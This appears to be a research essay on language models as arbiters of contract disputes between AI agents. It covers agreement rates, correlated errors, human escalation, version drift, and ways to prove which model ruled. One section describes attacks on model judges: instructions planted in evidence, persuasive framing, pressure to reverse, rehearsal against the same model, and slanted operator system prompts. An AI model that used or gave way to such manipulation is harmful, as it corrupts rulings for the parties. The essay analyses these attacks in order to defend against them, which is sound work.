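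Two agents that name a model in their appointing clause differ from Osman because nobody has delegated anything without permission. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* argues that parties may entrust part or all of a decision to AI, and that they would then have little room to annul the result. But the ruling may still be hard to enforce. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement under the Federal Arbitration Act is questionable if no human signs off on the award. In January 2026 the California Senate also approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Until courts settle whether such awards are enforceable, holding everything at stake in escrow is safer.

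### Agreement with UMA's results

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether models reach the same results as UMA. They collected 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025 and found 259 disputed markets that had since reached a final result. Five models each answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted as the model's answer.

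| Model | Agreed with the final result | Gave the same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The makers of all five models have since released stronger ones, but the second column would still matter for a newer arbiter. DeepSeek agreed with UMA most often, but its three runs did not all give the same answer in 32 of the 259 markets. A party whose arbiter runs once could win or lose such a case by luck. Running the model several times and taking the majority answer costs little, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

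The agreement figures probably overstate the models' independent judgment. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision but did not enforce this, and a web search can easily turn up the result of a famous dispute. They also give no score for a simple rule such as always answering "no", so it is hard to tell how much skill a score of 89 percent requires.

Some of the results may not come from votes. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution, and on Polymarket a single dispute does not lead to a token vote.

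A model that agrees with every UMA vote can still be inaccurate, because the votes can be wrong. DeepSeek disagreed with 27 of the 259 results, and its accuracy at that agreement rate depends on which results were wrong. Suppose 26 of the 259, about 10 percent, were wrong. If DeepSeek disagreed with all 26, it made one mistake and was right 99.6 percent of the time. If it agreed with all 26 and its 27 disagreements were with correct results, it made 53 mistakes and was right 79.5 percent of the time.

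The rules of the market on Zelensky's suit never defined "suit", so there is no correct answer against which to check a model's. A model's "no" may come from applying a sensible definition or from text reporting that UMA's voters said "no".

### Three models on 1,189 questions

Kota used Kalshi's results as the correct answers. Kalshi's own staff settle its markets, so these results are also an arbiter's rulings, but most of the questions have answers that anyone can look up. The sample contains 1,189 questions on markets that closed after May 2025. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and one from OpenAI. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano when describing the method and GPT-4o in the results, so it is unclear which one produced the figures. All of these models are now out of date.

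The best single model, DeepSeek, was right on 82.42 percent of the questions. A majority vote of all three models reached 82.93 percent, and a vote weighted by each model's confidence reached 83.43 percent. Using three models instead of one added about 12 correct answers. Kota calls this gain significant, but the published tests compare the two ways of voting only with each other and with debate.

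If the models' mistakes were independent, voting would have helped much more. Three voters who are each right 82 percent of the time produce a correct majority when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.551 + 0.363 = 91.4%

Kota measured how far the models' mistakes overlap. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 would mean that both fail on exactly the same questions. The three pairs had correlations of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69, averaging 0.60. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

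For two models that are each wrong 18 percent of the time, with correlation r, the chance that both are wrong on the same question is

0.18² + r × 0.18 × 0.82.

With r = 0 this is 3.2 percent. With r = 0.60 it is 12.1 percent, almost four times as much.

A majority is wrong when at least two models are wrong. Adding up the three pairs counts each question on which all three fail three times, so two of those counts have to come off again. All three models failed on 114 questions, or 9.6 percent. Independent models would have done so on about seven. The majority's error rate is therefore

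3 × 12.1% − 2 × 9.6% = 17.1%,

which leaves 82.9 percent correct, as Kota found. The overlap in mistakes accounts for the whole gap between 91.4 and 82.9 percent.

This weakens GenLayer's argument about model diversity. Appeals that add more models can correct an unlucky draw of validators, but if most available models share a mistake, a larger panel will usually make it too. The parties could test candidate models on the same questions and look for ones whose errors overlap less. A slightly weaker model that fails on different questions may help a panel more than a third strong one.

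### Does debate help?

Kota also had the models debate. After answering alone, each model read the other two models' anonymized answers and reasoning, and could then change its own answer. Accuracy after the debate was 76.11 percent, well below that of any single model. Kota suggests that confidently wrong models led others to abandon correct answers.

The counts don't support that explanation. On the questions that both methods covered, debate got 80 fewer right than voting. But the models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 times from right to wrong and 43 times from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. Most of the loss must have arisen before any model read another's reasoning. When all three models agreed in the first round of the debate experiment, they were right 80 percent of the time, against 88 percent for unanimous answers in the voting experiment. The first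 round was supposed to work the same way as the vote, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

The experiment therefore shows little about whether arbiters should debate. Kota cites earlier work in which debate between three models raised accuracy in arithmetic from about 70 to 95 percent. A model can check the steps in another's arithmetic and find the error. An argument about whether synthetic data counts as research has no such steps, so a persuasive model may win whether or not it has the better reading. Having each model answer alone first, and recording those answers, would at least show which models changed sides.

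### When to send a case to people

Kota's most useful result is that disagreement among the three models can identify the cases a person should decide. The models gave the same answer on 978 questions and were right on 88 percent of them. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58 percent of the time, not much better than a coin toss.

The models' confidence scores also helped identify correct answers when the models were unanimous, but made almost no difference on split votes. Kota divided the questions at 0.91, the median of the models' average confidence. The three models were unanimous and above that level on 563 questions (47 percent of the total), and got all but 12 of those right (97.87 percent). Unanimous answers with lower confidence were right 75 percent of the time.

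A service could therefore let the models settle the unanimous, confident cases and pass the rest to people. Kota set the threshold and measured the accuracy on the same questions, so a service would have to test the rule on new ones. The rule would also send 53 percent of the cases to people, which is a lot for agents that make thousands of small deals a day.

Whether a human panel is worth paying for depends on the amount in dispute. Suppose a panel costs $300 and is wrong 10 percent of the time. The models are wrong on about 25 percent of the unanimous cases with lower confidence. Escalating such a case lowers the chance of a mistake by 15 percentage points, which is worth $300 once the amount in dispute reaches $2,000. The hospital's $100,000 dispute should clearly be escalated, while for the hotel room in Portland it would make more sense to accept the models' answer. Escalating the unanimous,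 confident cases would lead to more mistakes, because under these assumptions the panel is wrong more often than the models.

The rule is less reliable for disputes over meaning. Three models may agree confidently that selling synthetic records is "research" because they learned the word from similar text, and their agreement is then poor evidence of what a hospital and a research firm meant by it. Kota's results also suggest caution, because the confidence-weighted vote was right on 93 percent of sports questions but only 66 percent of those about cryptocurrency and 58 percent of those about companies. Kota attributes the low scores partly to thin evidence and partly to ambiguous rules.

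### Words instead of facts

One of Kota's examples resembles a contract dispute. The market was on whether "Star" would appear on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*, and its rules showed that this meant the word in the lyrics. One model took "Star" to be a performer's name and answered "no". The other two looked for the word but missed it, and also answered "no". A careful reader of the rules would have avoided the first mistake, and a newer model probably would too. The hospital's licence is harder because a careful reader can find support for both sides.

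In 2024, Kevin Newsom, an American federal appeals judge, asked three language models ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". The court in *United States v. Deleon* had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. The models' answers varied in detail but shared a common core, and Newsom concluded that models might be a useful aid to interpretation.

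Purushothama, Min and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025). They found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different interpretation, and that models' judgments matched those of human readers only weakly to moderately. The two results are compatible because Newsom repeated one question, while Purushothama and colleagues changed how they asked it. A model can look stable in three identical runs, as most did for Wen and colleagues, and still change its answer when someone rephrases the question.

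*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests two ways to reduce such variation. One gives the model instructions based on legal canons, the traditional rules for reading statutes. Under one well-known canon, a general word at the end of a list covers only things similar to those listed before it. The other method rewrites the rule itself over several rounds to leave less room for disagreement. The paper reports "initial promise" for both.

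The second paragraph of the hospital's clause does a similar job to the canons, because it tells the arbiter to apply the signing-day meaning first and the purpose of the licence second. The order matters because many canons have an opposite that lawyers cite just as readily, as the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn showed in 1950. A model given canons without an order of priority can therefore still justify either answer. More consistent answers are not necessarily better, since an instruction can push every model towards the same bad reading.

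The parties could ask a model to find ambiguous words before they sign. Wen and colleagues tested something similar by giving four models the rules of 549 markets that ended in a dispute and 549 that didn't, and asking which would be disputed. The best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and caught only a third of the disputes. Wen and colleagues infer that events after a market opens cause most disputes and that the wording of the rules matters less. The models may also just have been bad at spotting ambiguity. On either explanation, a model asked to review the licence would probably not have flagged "research" as a problem.

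The parties can still test the arbiter's reading when a dispute arises. The software can ask each model whether the sale of synthetic records is research, then ask in a separate run whether it falls outside research. It can also repeat the questions with the two sides' statements in the opposite order. If the answers contradict each other, the models are not interpreting the word consistently, and the clause should send the case to a person. For the hospital's licence, these extra runs would cost a few dollars at most.

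## How a model arbiter can be corrupted

A party with $100,000 at stake can't bribe a model as it could bribe token voters, but it writes part of what the model reads and may be able to test its submissions on the same model first. The company that runs the model can change the ruling more directly, and someone who controls enough of a panel can decide the ruling without persuading anyone.

### Submissions written to sway the model

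The crudest method is to plant instructions to the judge in the evidence, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of up to 73.8 percent against small models with public weights. Better-designed judges resist it. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) studies Jev, a commercial model that returns only a probability, an option or a score, and cites a finding that planted instructions steer 1.8 percent of its decisions.

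Jev was much easier to persuade. When Wang and colleagues added outsiders' comments that argued for a wrong answer without adding any facts, Jev reversed 34.7 percent of its correct decisions. The rate was 47 to 67 percent on five other models. These rates are for an attacker who can practice on the model with up to 100 queries per case.

Their defence is to ask the model again without the outsiders' comments and accept a changed decision only if the model still reaches it. This blocked every attack they replayed and needed at most one extra query. It suits a customer-service ticket, where a passing commenter has no right to be heard, but the hospital and the firm do have that right. Because they agree on the facts, everything useful they can tell the arbiter is argument, and ignoring it would exclude good arguments along with bad ones. The parties could instead use the second run as a warning,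 with a person deciding whether the change is justified if their statements alter the ruling.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes other defences that either filter out suspicious text before the judge sees it or add protective wording to the judge's instructions. Both mainly help against planted orders. A filter would not catch a well-written paragraph on why synthetic records count as research, because the paragraph contains nothing odd.

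Persuasion can bias a model's judgment even when there is a right answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 judges tested gave wrong solutions to maths problems higher marks when the solutions included persuasive language. GPT-4o, the most robust, raised its scores by up to 4.2 percent.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested something closer to a real arbitration. They took 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed, had four models write arguments for each side, and asked models in 20 set-ups to decide. Each of these advocates appeared on either side at random, so each would have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 percent of trials before the most resistant judge and in over 90 percent before the least resistant.

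Some of this is legitimate, because a judge should respond to a better argument. But showing the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case narrowed the gap only slightly, so how the arguments were presented probably mattered as well as their legal content.

The order of the arguments also affected who won, although it has no legal significance. Reversing it changed the winner in 11 percent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58 percent with GPT-5 Nano on minimal reasoning. GPT-5 Nano had looked like one of the hardest judges to persuade, apparently because its answers were close to random. Parties who want an arbiter that resists clever advocates should therefore test it with the statements in both orders. Otherwise, they may choose one that can't follow an argument.

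### Asking the model to think again

A losing party may be able to ask a model arbiter to reconsider. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) finds that model judges give stable answers when someone repeats the question, but often reverse themselves when someone challenges the answer, especially with a claim of authority. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tests nine judges under similar pressure and gives automated appeals against content moderation as a case where such reversals could matter.

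Suttle and Lillis found large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55 to 66 percent of trials when it was shown that decision followed by an argument against it, but in only 11 to 18 percent when it was shown the argument alone. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its decision less often when it was shown the earlier one. All these models have successors, so the parties would have to test the model they plan to name as arbiter.

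An appeal is safer if a fresh run of the model receives both sides' statements but no information about who won the first time, because the loser then has no earlier answer to argue against.

### Rehearsing against the arbiter

A party that knows which model will rule on a dispute can rehearse its arguments before an exact copy of that model. Lawyers who rehearse before a mock jury are practicing on different people from the ones who will decide the case.

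Suppose the firm's statement has a 20 percent chance of winning, and each new draft has the same chance independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 drafts wins is

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%.

Real drafts resemble one another, so the gain would be smaller, but each trial costs so little that the firm could try thousands.

Choosing a model with public weights makes this easier. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) warns that such models let an attacker search offline for inputs that mislead them. The provider of a closed model could at least limit and log trial queries, but that would be only a partial defence, because Wang and colleagues' attacker also had no access to the model's weights and needed at most 100 queries per case.

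The parties could instead name five models and draw one at random after both sides have filed. This helps less than it seems to, because a text that misleads one model often misleads others. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that 50.5 to 62.6 percent of attacks carried over between open models. If a party prepared a winning text for one of the five, it would meet that model in one case out of five and a different one in the other four. Its chance of success would be between

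0.2 + 0.8 × 50.5% = 60% and 0.2 + 0.8 × 62.6% = 70%.

These rates are for planted orders, and honest-looking arguments may carry over more or less often. A determined party could also practice against all five beforehand.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal article on using models to interpret contracts, likens underhanded steering of a model to bribing an expert. It calls for severe and visible penalties, and for parties to disclose how they set up the model and which tools it could use. Penalties should deter a party that has to produce its records in court, but they will do less to deter one that practices the manipulation on its own computers and deletes the drafts.

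Equal access may be more realistic than a ban. If the firm and the hospital can both rehearse, the arbiter at least receives each side's best statement, although the side with more money and more old cases will still be better prepared.

### When the arbiter prefers its own kind

A party may also have an advantage it did nothing to get. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The difference was 2.94 positions for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Because all the judges ranked the same answers, a model could not score high on this measure just by writing good ones.

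Hiding the authors' names does not protect against this preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the preference fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15.

The preference extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models and never let a judge see its own writing. Judges still gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support. Text from the same family was easier for the judge to predict, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61 percent, so much of the preference may be for familiar writing.

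If the hospital's agent and the arbiter run on the same model, the hospital's statement will probably resemble the arbiter's own writing. Neither experiment measured rulings, and nobody can convert 1.22 positions in a ranking into a chance of winning a case. But even a small preference could decide who gets the $100,000 in a close dispute.

Shared concepts are a bigger worry than shared style. An arbiter built on the same updated model as the firm's agent would probably count synthetic records as research, as the agent does, even if human lawyers wrote both statements. Having a third model rewrite the statements in one neutral style might remove the arbiter's preference for familiar writing, but not the shared concept. To avoid sharing the concept, the parties need an arbiter from a model family that neither agent uses.

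### The operator

The operator of a model arbiter can corrupt its rulings through the system prompt, the standing instructions the operator gives the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found attacks through the system prompt considerably more effective than attacks through submissions. In the hospital's case, the operator could decide the outcome by adding one line telling the model to read unclear terms in the buyer's favour, and the ruling need not mention that instruction.

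The operator can also run a different model from the one named in the appointing clause. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, in which 11 gave outputs that did not match those of the original weights. The motive is probably to save money, because a smaller or compressed model is cheaper to run. An operator with no stake in the dispute may therefore still give the parties a worse judge than they agreed on.

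Finally, somebody holds the key used to sign the ruling. Arbitova's *The arbiter* documents a small service in which one team has all these powers. Arbitova provides escrow for deals between agents, so far only on a test network. When a buyer disputes a delivery, Claude reads the deal's verification file, the seller's delivery and the buyer's complaint, and proposes a split of the money with a confidence score. If the score is below 0.85, a human reviews the case. The arbiter's key then signs the split, and the escrow contract carries it out.

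The contract receives a case number, two shares and a hash of the published reasoning. The hash shows whether anyone later changed the reasoning, but not whether Claude wrote it. Anyone with the key, including a thief, could submit a split that Claude never proposed and attach their own reasoning. The loser can complain on GitHub, and the team may pay compensation out of its fees if it agrees that the ruling was wrong, but nobody can reverse the original payment.

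Arbitova openly acknowledges this. It argues that using one known arbiter who publishes every ruling is more honest than pretending to be decentralized before the system has handled real disputes. A single arbiter is reasonable for a test, but when real money is in escrow, the contract should also require a signature from someone outside the team, who first checks that the split matches the model's output.

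### Panels and pools

A panel spreads the power to decide, but its members may collude. Stone points out that four corrupt arbitrators can control a panel that needs four votes out of five. If an attacker controls 20 percent of a large pool and the draw is fair, the chance of getting at least four seats is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.7%.

An attacker with 40 percent of the pool has an 8.7 percent chance of getting enough seats to force a decision, and one with 60 percent has a 34 percent chance. Preventing a decision is much easier because it takes only two seats. An attacker with 20 percent of the pool gets at least two seats 26 percent of the time, which is useful to a party that gains from delay.

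ADRP follows the latest ruling and checks only one signature on it, so a single corrupt arbitrator could replace the panel's decision by signing a second ruling before the money moves. Stone does address the related risk of false dates, by proposing that three of five independent services confirm when a ruling was signed.

Models on a panel can vote together without conspiring, because one company may host them all or one rehearsed statement may persuade every member. Whoever selects the pool can also influence results without corrupting any member. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel led to a different winner than a balanced panel chose in 18.5 percent of comparisons.

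Stone recommends choosing a pool with varied operators, jurisdictions and model makers, arranging regular audits by an independent panel, and watching for pairs of arbitrators that agree suspiciously often. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of collusion when the arbitrators are models, because honest models make many of the same mistakes. Audits are more promising, provided the organisation that selects the pool doesn't also choose the auditors.

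### Proving which model ruled

The parties have three ways to check that the ruling came from the model named in the appointing clause. The first uses secure hardware, a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. The checking party sends a new random number, and the chip signs it along with a hash of the software it has loaded, so an operator can't reuse an old signature. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports low overhead for a prototype that runs language models this way. The parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the design does not cover attacks that infer secrets from, for example, timing or power use.

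A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a manufacturer. The operator attaches a file that lets anyone check that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. *DiFR* (2025) considered this impractical, citing a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a request of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) on a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, using one graphics processor. This proof costs 6.4 cents, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

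The hospital's case might fill 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words. Solberg's system takes 398 seconds to prove that many tokens. At the same price, that would cost about 28 cents, so cost is no longer an objection for a $100,000 dispute.

Sable has other limits. Its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. On a standard text, this version's first choice of next token matches the original's only 86.3 percent of the time, so the parties would have to test that version and name it as their arbiter. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for open models. FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to read the input.

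A ruling needs a stricter proof than most output, because changing one word from "yes" to "no" reverses it. According to Solberg, FlashProve checks a single token by default. That check could show that the model answered "no" after a given text, but if the text included the model's reasoning, an operator could have rewritten the reasoning first. Song's design checks random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. This is enough to catch a provider substituting a cheaper model, but it does not protect a one-word answer. Sable covers every token of the reply.

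The third way is to run the case again. With an open model, each party can do this for about the price of the original ruling, as long as the operator hands over the full input and the random seed. Small numerical differences between computers occasionally change an answer, so a single mismatch doesn't prove fraud. The comparison is reliable over a longer text. *DiFR* can distinguish a heavily compressed substitute from the real model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Outsiders can't re-run a closed model independently. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that they can only compare its answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't establish which model it is.

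For the hospital's licence, the simplest arrangement is an open model whose weights, instructions and settings both sides identify by hash in the appointing clause. Each side re-runs the case, and they pay for a proof only if the results differ. But an open model is the easiest kind for a party to rehearse against, so the parties have to decide whether they are more worried about the operator or about each other.

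None of these checks shows that the reading was fair. A ruling can have a valid proof even if the model is biased toward buyers, was misled by a rehearsed statement, or had slanted instructions that both parties failed to notice when they signed.

### A model in place of a trusted person

Shumailov and colleagues go further and propose that a model could replace the trusted intermediary people use when they don't want to show each other private information. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, but the business doesn't want to reveal its code. Both agree on a model and a question, and the model inspects the system and can answer only "yes" or "no".

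Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting a model as an intermediary. The model must keep no memory of earlier cases, so it can't leak one party's secrets or treat anyone differently because of the past. The parties must be able to verify what information goes in and out, and that the right model is running with the right instructions. And the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. In January 2025, they considered all three "only partially achievable". They still expected the parties to need a neutral host that everyone trusts, so the parties would be shifting some of their trust from a human intermediary to the host.

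Such an arrangement would let the hospital show the arbiter real patient records without showing them to the firm. But two of the safeguards would make the arbiter less useful. A model that can output only "yes" or "no" leaks very little, but it can't give written reasons. Duddu and He's prototype allows longer answers and has a second program rephrase anything that would reveal private data, so it might be able to give reasons without the sensitive details. A model without memory also can't follow its earlier rulings unless someone includes them in the file.

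When the dispute is over a word, the hardest condition to verify is that the model is good enough. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on whether a graph colouring obeyed a simple rule, and it was right 35 percent of the time. Current models are far stronger, and anyone can check their answers to a question like that, but there is no answer key for the meaning of a disputed word like "research".

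### Compared with a human arbiter

Human arbiters have weaknesses that models lack. They may want money or future appointments, or owe someone a favour. They also respond to good advocates, but nobody can measure this the way Suttle and Lillis did, because a judge can't rehear a case with different lawyers and no memory of the first hearing. Courts have long experience with corrupt arbitrators, and in the United States they can set aside an award obtained by corruption or fraud.

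A weakness in a model arbiter can be exploited in every case that names that model. Bribing human arbitrators usually affects one case at a time, because the briber has to approach each one separately, and any of them may refuse or call the police. If finding a weakness in a model costs $50,000, nobody would do it to win a single $1,000 dispute, but across 1,000 such disputes it costs $50 each. The attacker also doesn't risk being reported by the arbiter, and each ruling may look reasonable on its own.

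After a weakness in a model arbiter comes to light, investigators can re-run every past case without the suspect text and see which rulings change, which is impossible with a human arbitrator who took bribes for years. They can do this only if the operator kept the case files and the version of the model that made the rulings is still available.

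## Updating, retiring and replacing the arbiter

The model named in an appointing clause today will probably have a successor within months, and the successor may rule differently on the same case. The three Kleros members cited earlier tested this and published the results on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog in July 2026.

### The same 99 disputes, one version later

The disputes came from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange that sends some of its customers' complaints to Kleros's human juries. The complaints were about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. The testers gave 99 of these cases to ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, along with the decision rules the jurors had used. ChatGPT ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude in 14. Claude's rulings were closer to the juries' decisions.

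They then ran the same cases through Claude Opus 4.8, the next version, which agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 of them. Of the 11 rulings that changed, ten went from the customer to the company and one went the other way. This single update cut customer wins from 14 to 5, most of the way to ChatGPT's results.

The testers read the models' reasons and concluded that Opus 4.8 applied a stricter burden of proof, the rule about who loses when the evidence is thin. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication records linking the charge to the customer. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. It considered a data breach elsewhere more likely than a failure by Lemon.

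Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, whereas courts in many countries read ambiguous standard terms against the business that wrote them. The change in the model's reading is the more worrying one for parties who disagree about a word, because the contract and the instructions were the same in both runs.

If the update had not changed Claude's leaning, each changed ruling would have been equally likely to go either way. The chance that at least ten of 11 would go in the same direction is then

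2 × (11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 1.2%.

Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the changes, but it could account for many of them. The article reports no repeat runs of the same version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) provides a rough baseline from a different task, comparing chatbots' answers. Four models judged each comparison ten times, with the version fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Depending on the model, 0.13 to 9.7 percent of verdicts still changed between runs. At the highest rate, about ten of 99 rulings would change without any update. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Opus 4.7 and later versions reject changes to the temperature setting, so the Kleros testers could not have lowered it.

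The test also covers only one company and one set of instructions, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its ruling. The testers work for a firm that sells human juries, and they recommend large, randomly chosen panels of models, which would closely resemble their own product. Even so, their finding suggests an easy improvement to the hospital's clause, which doesn't yet say who loses if the arguments are evenly balanced. Specifying this would leave one less thing that an update could change.

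### Updates can go either way

Updating an arbiter model can make it either stricter or more lenient, which makes updates harder for parties to plan for. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Strictness changed in all five pairs, but not always in the same direction. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points harsher in version 4.6. Amazon's Nova Lite became 125 points more lenient.

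An update can also stop a model from telling cases apart. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient and Gemma probably became stricter. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one. The parties to a single dispute would be unable to notice such a failure because they would see only one ruling, with sensible reasons.

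Marks for essays and proposals are only indirect evidence about rulings on contract terms. But an arbiter that answers "yes" or "no" also has to decide how strong a case must be for a "yes", and that threshold can shift in the same way.

### Keeping the old version

A pinned version is one exact release of a model, named in the agreement. Pinning keeps the weights the same, though Ayyagari's results show that it doesn't make every ruling repeatable. The bigger problem is that the provider can withdraw the version.

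Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year, until August 2026, and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, until 30 November 2026. The two versions in the Kleros test will remain available, one until at least 16 April 2027 and the other until at least 28 May 2027.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but warns that preview models may get as little as two weeks. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving only three months' notice without explaining why.

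If the parties to the hospital's two-year licence had pinned either company's newest model on signing day, that model could easily have become unavailable before the licence ended. Sixty days is also a short time to agree on a replacement, particularly if the parties are already in dispute.

Companies that host other companies' models can set their own dates for withdrawing them. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through a study, after the provider restricted it as a legacy model. Ayyagari had to abandon a planned comparison because an older version of Gemini Pro was no longer on the hosting platform.

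A company can retire a model without deleting it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models and says the company hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. Neither would help parties who need a ruling next month. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. This could suit an arbitration institution whose model is named in thousands of contracts, but it would probably cost too much for a single hospital.

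If the arbiter is a model with open weights, the parties can keep their own copy. A hosting company may still drop the model. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* listed OpenAI's two open models for removal on 1 May. But anyone who has stored the weights can run them elsewhere, and renting suitable hardware for an afternoon is cheap compared with a $100,000 dispute. The parties should also store the software and settings, because the same weights can give a different answer in a different set-up.

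A pinned model also keeps its flaws. If someone finds a way to manipulate it, the maker's fix will come in a new version that the contract doesn't allow. The model's knowledge also stops at a fixed date, so the parties may have to explain newer products in their statements. The fixed date is an advantage for the hospital's clause, because the arbiter has to apply the meaning "research" had when the contract was signed, and a model released around then has not learned how people used the word later.

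### Letting the arbiter update

A clause can instead name "the latest version" of a model. The parties then never have to look for a replacement, and they benefit from better models. The danger is that an update could determine who wins a dispute, and that both parties could anticipate this.

Suppose the old version classifies the sale of synthetic records as research in 40 percent of trial runs and the new one does so in 70 percent. Either side can test both versions while they are available. The hospital would file immediately, and the firm would try to delay the case until the new version takes over. The difference of 30 percentage points is worth $30,000 to the side that gets the version it prefers.

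The parties can remove this incentive by using the version of the arbiter from a date that neither can move after the dispute begins. The day the disputed activity started works better than the day of filing, if the version from that day is still available.

### Testing a successor

An acceptance test is a set of decided cases that a new arbiter must rule on before it may replace the old one. Suppose a candidate repeats the old ruling in all 300 of them. If it changes rulings at a true rate r, the chance of seeing no change in 300 cases is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

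r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0%.

The parties can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent for cases like those in the test. In a test of only 20 cases, a candidate that changes 11 percent of rulings, as Opus 4.8 did, would still show no changes 9 percent of the time.

Requiring a perfect match would also exclude good candidates, because the old arbiter might fail the test itself. At Ayyagari's lowest rate of change, 0.13 percent, a model would repeat all 300 of its rulings only 68 percent of the time. At 5 percent, it would almost never do so. The parties should therefore run the old arbiter on every case several times and record how often its rulings change. They have to do this while the old arbiter is still available, and the safest time is the day they sign.

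The test has to compare the old and new arbiters' rulings case by case, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a count of how often each side wins. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three benchmarks, but the newer model was reliably worse on 5.0 to 8.3 percent of the questions. Similarly, a new arbiter could rule for hospitals exactly as often as the old one and still reverse dozens of rulings. The test then has to check, as with the Kleros data, whether the changes favour one side.

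Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 model calls with three possible outcomes. If the new model gives most cases the same score, nobody should use it. If it ranks the cases in a different order, users should keep the old model or score everything again. If it keeps the order but is harsher or more lenient, they can correct the scores. If an arbiter reports the probability that an activity is research, the parties could make this correction by moving the threshold for "yes" from 50 percent to, say, 60. They can't do this with only a "yes" or "no", so the test should ask for probabilities even if the rulings don't include them.

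Their results also show that test cases can understate or exaggerate how much a model change affects decisions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed about which side of a threshold a proposal fell on in 12.5 percent of the 48 test cases, but in 33 percent of a larger pool. Correcting the scores reduced the disagreement in the larger pool to 19 percent. With Gemma, the test cases exaggerated the change.

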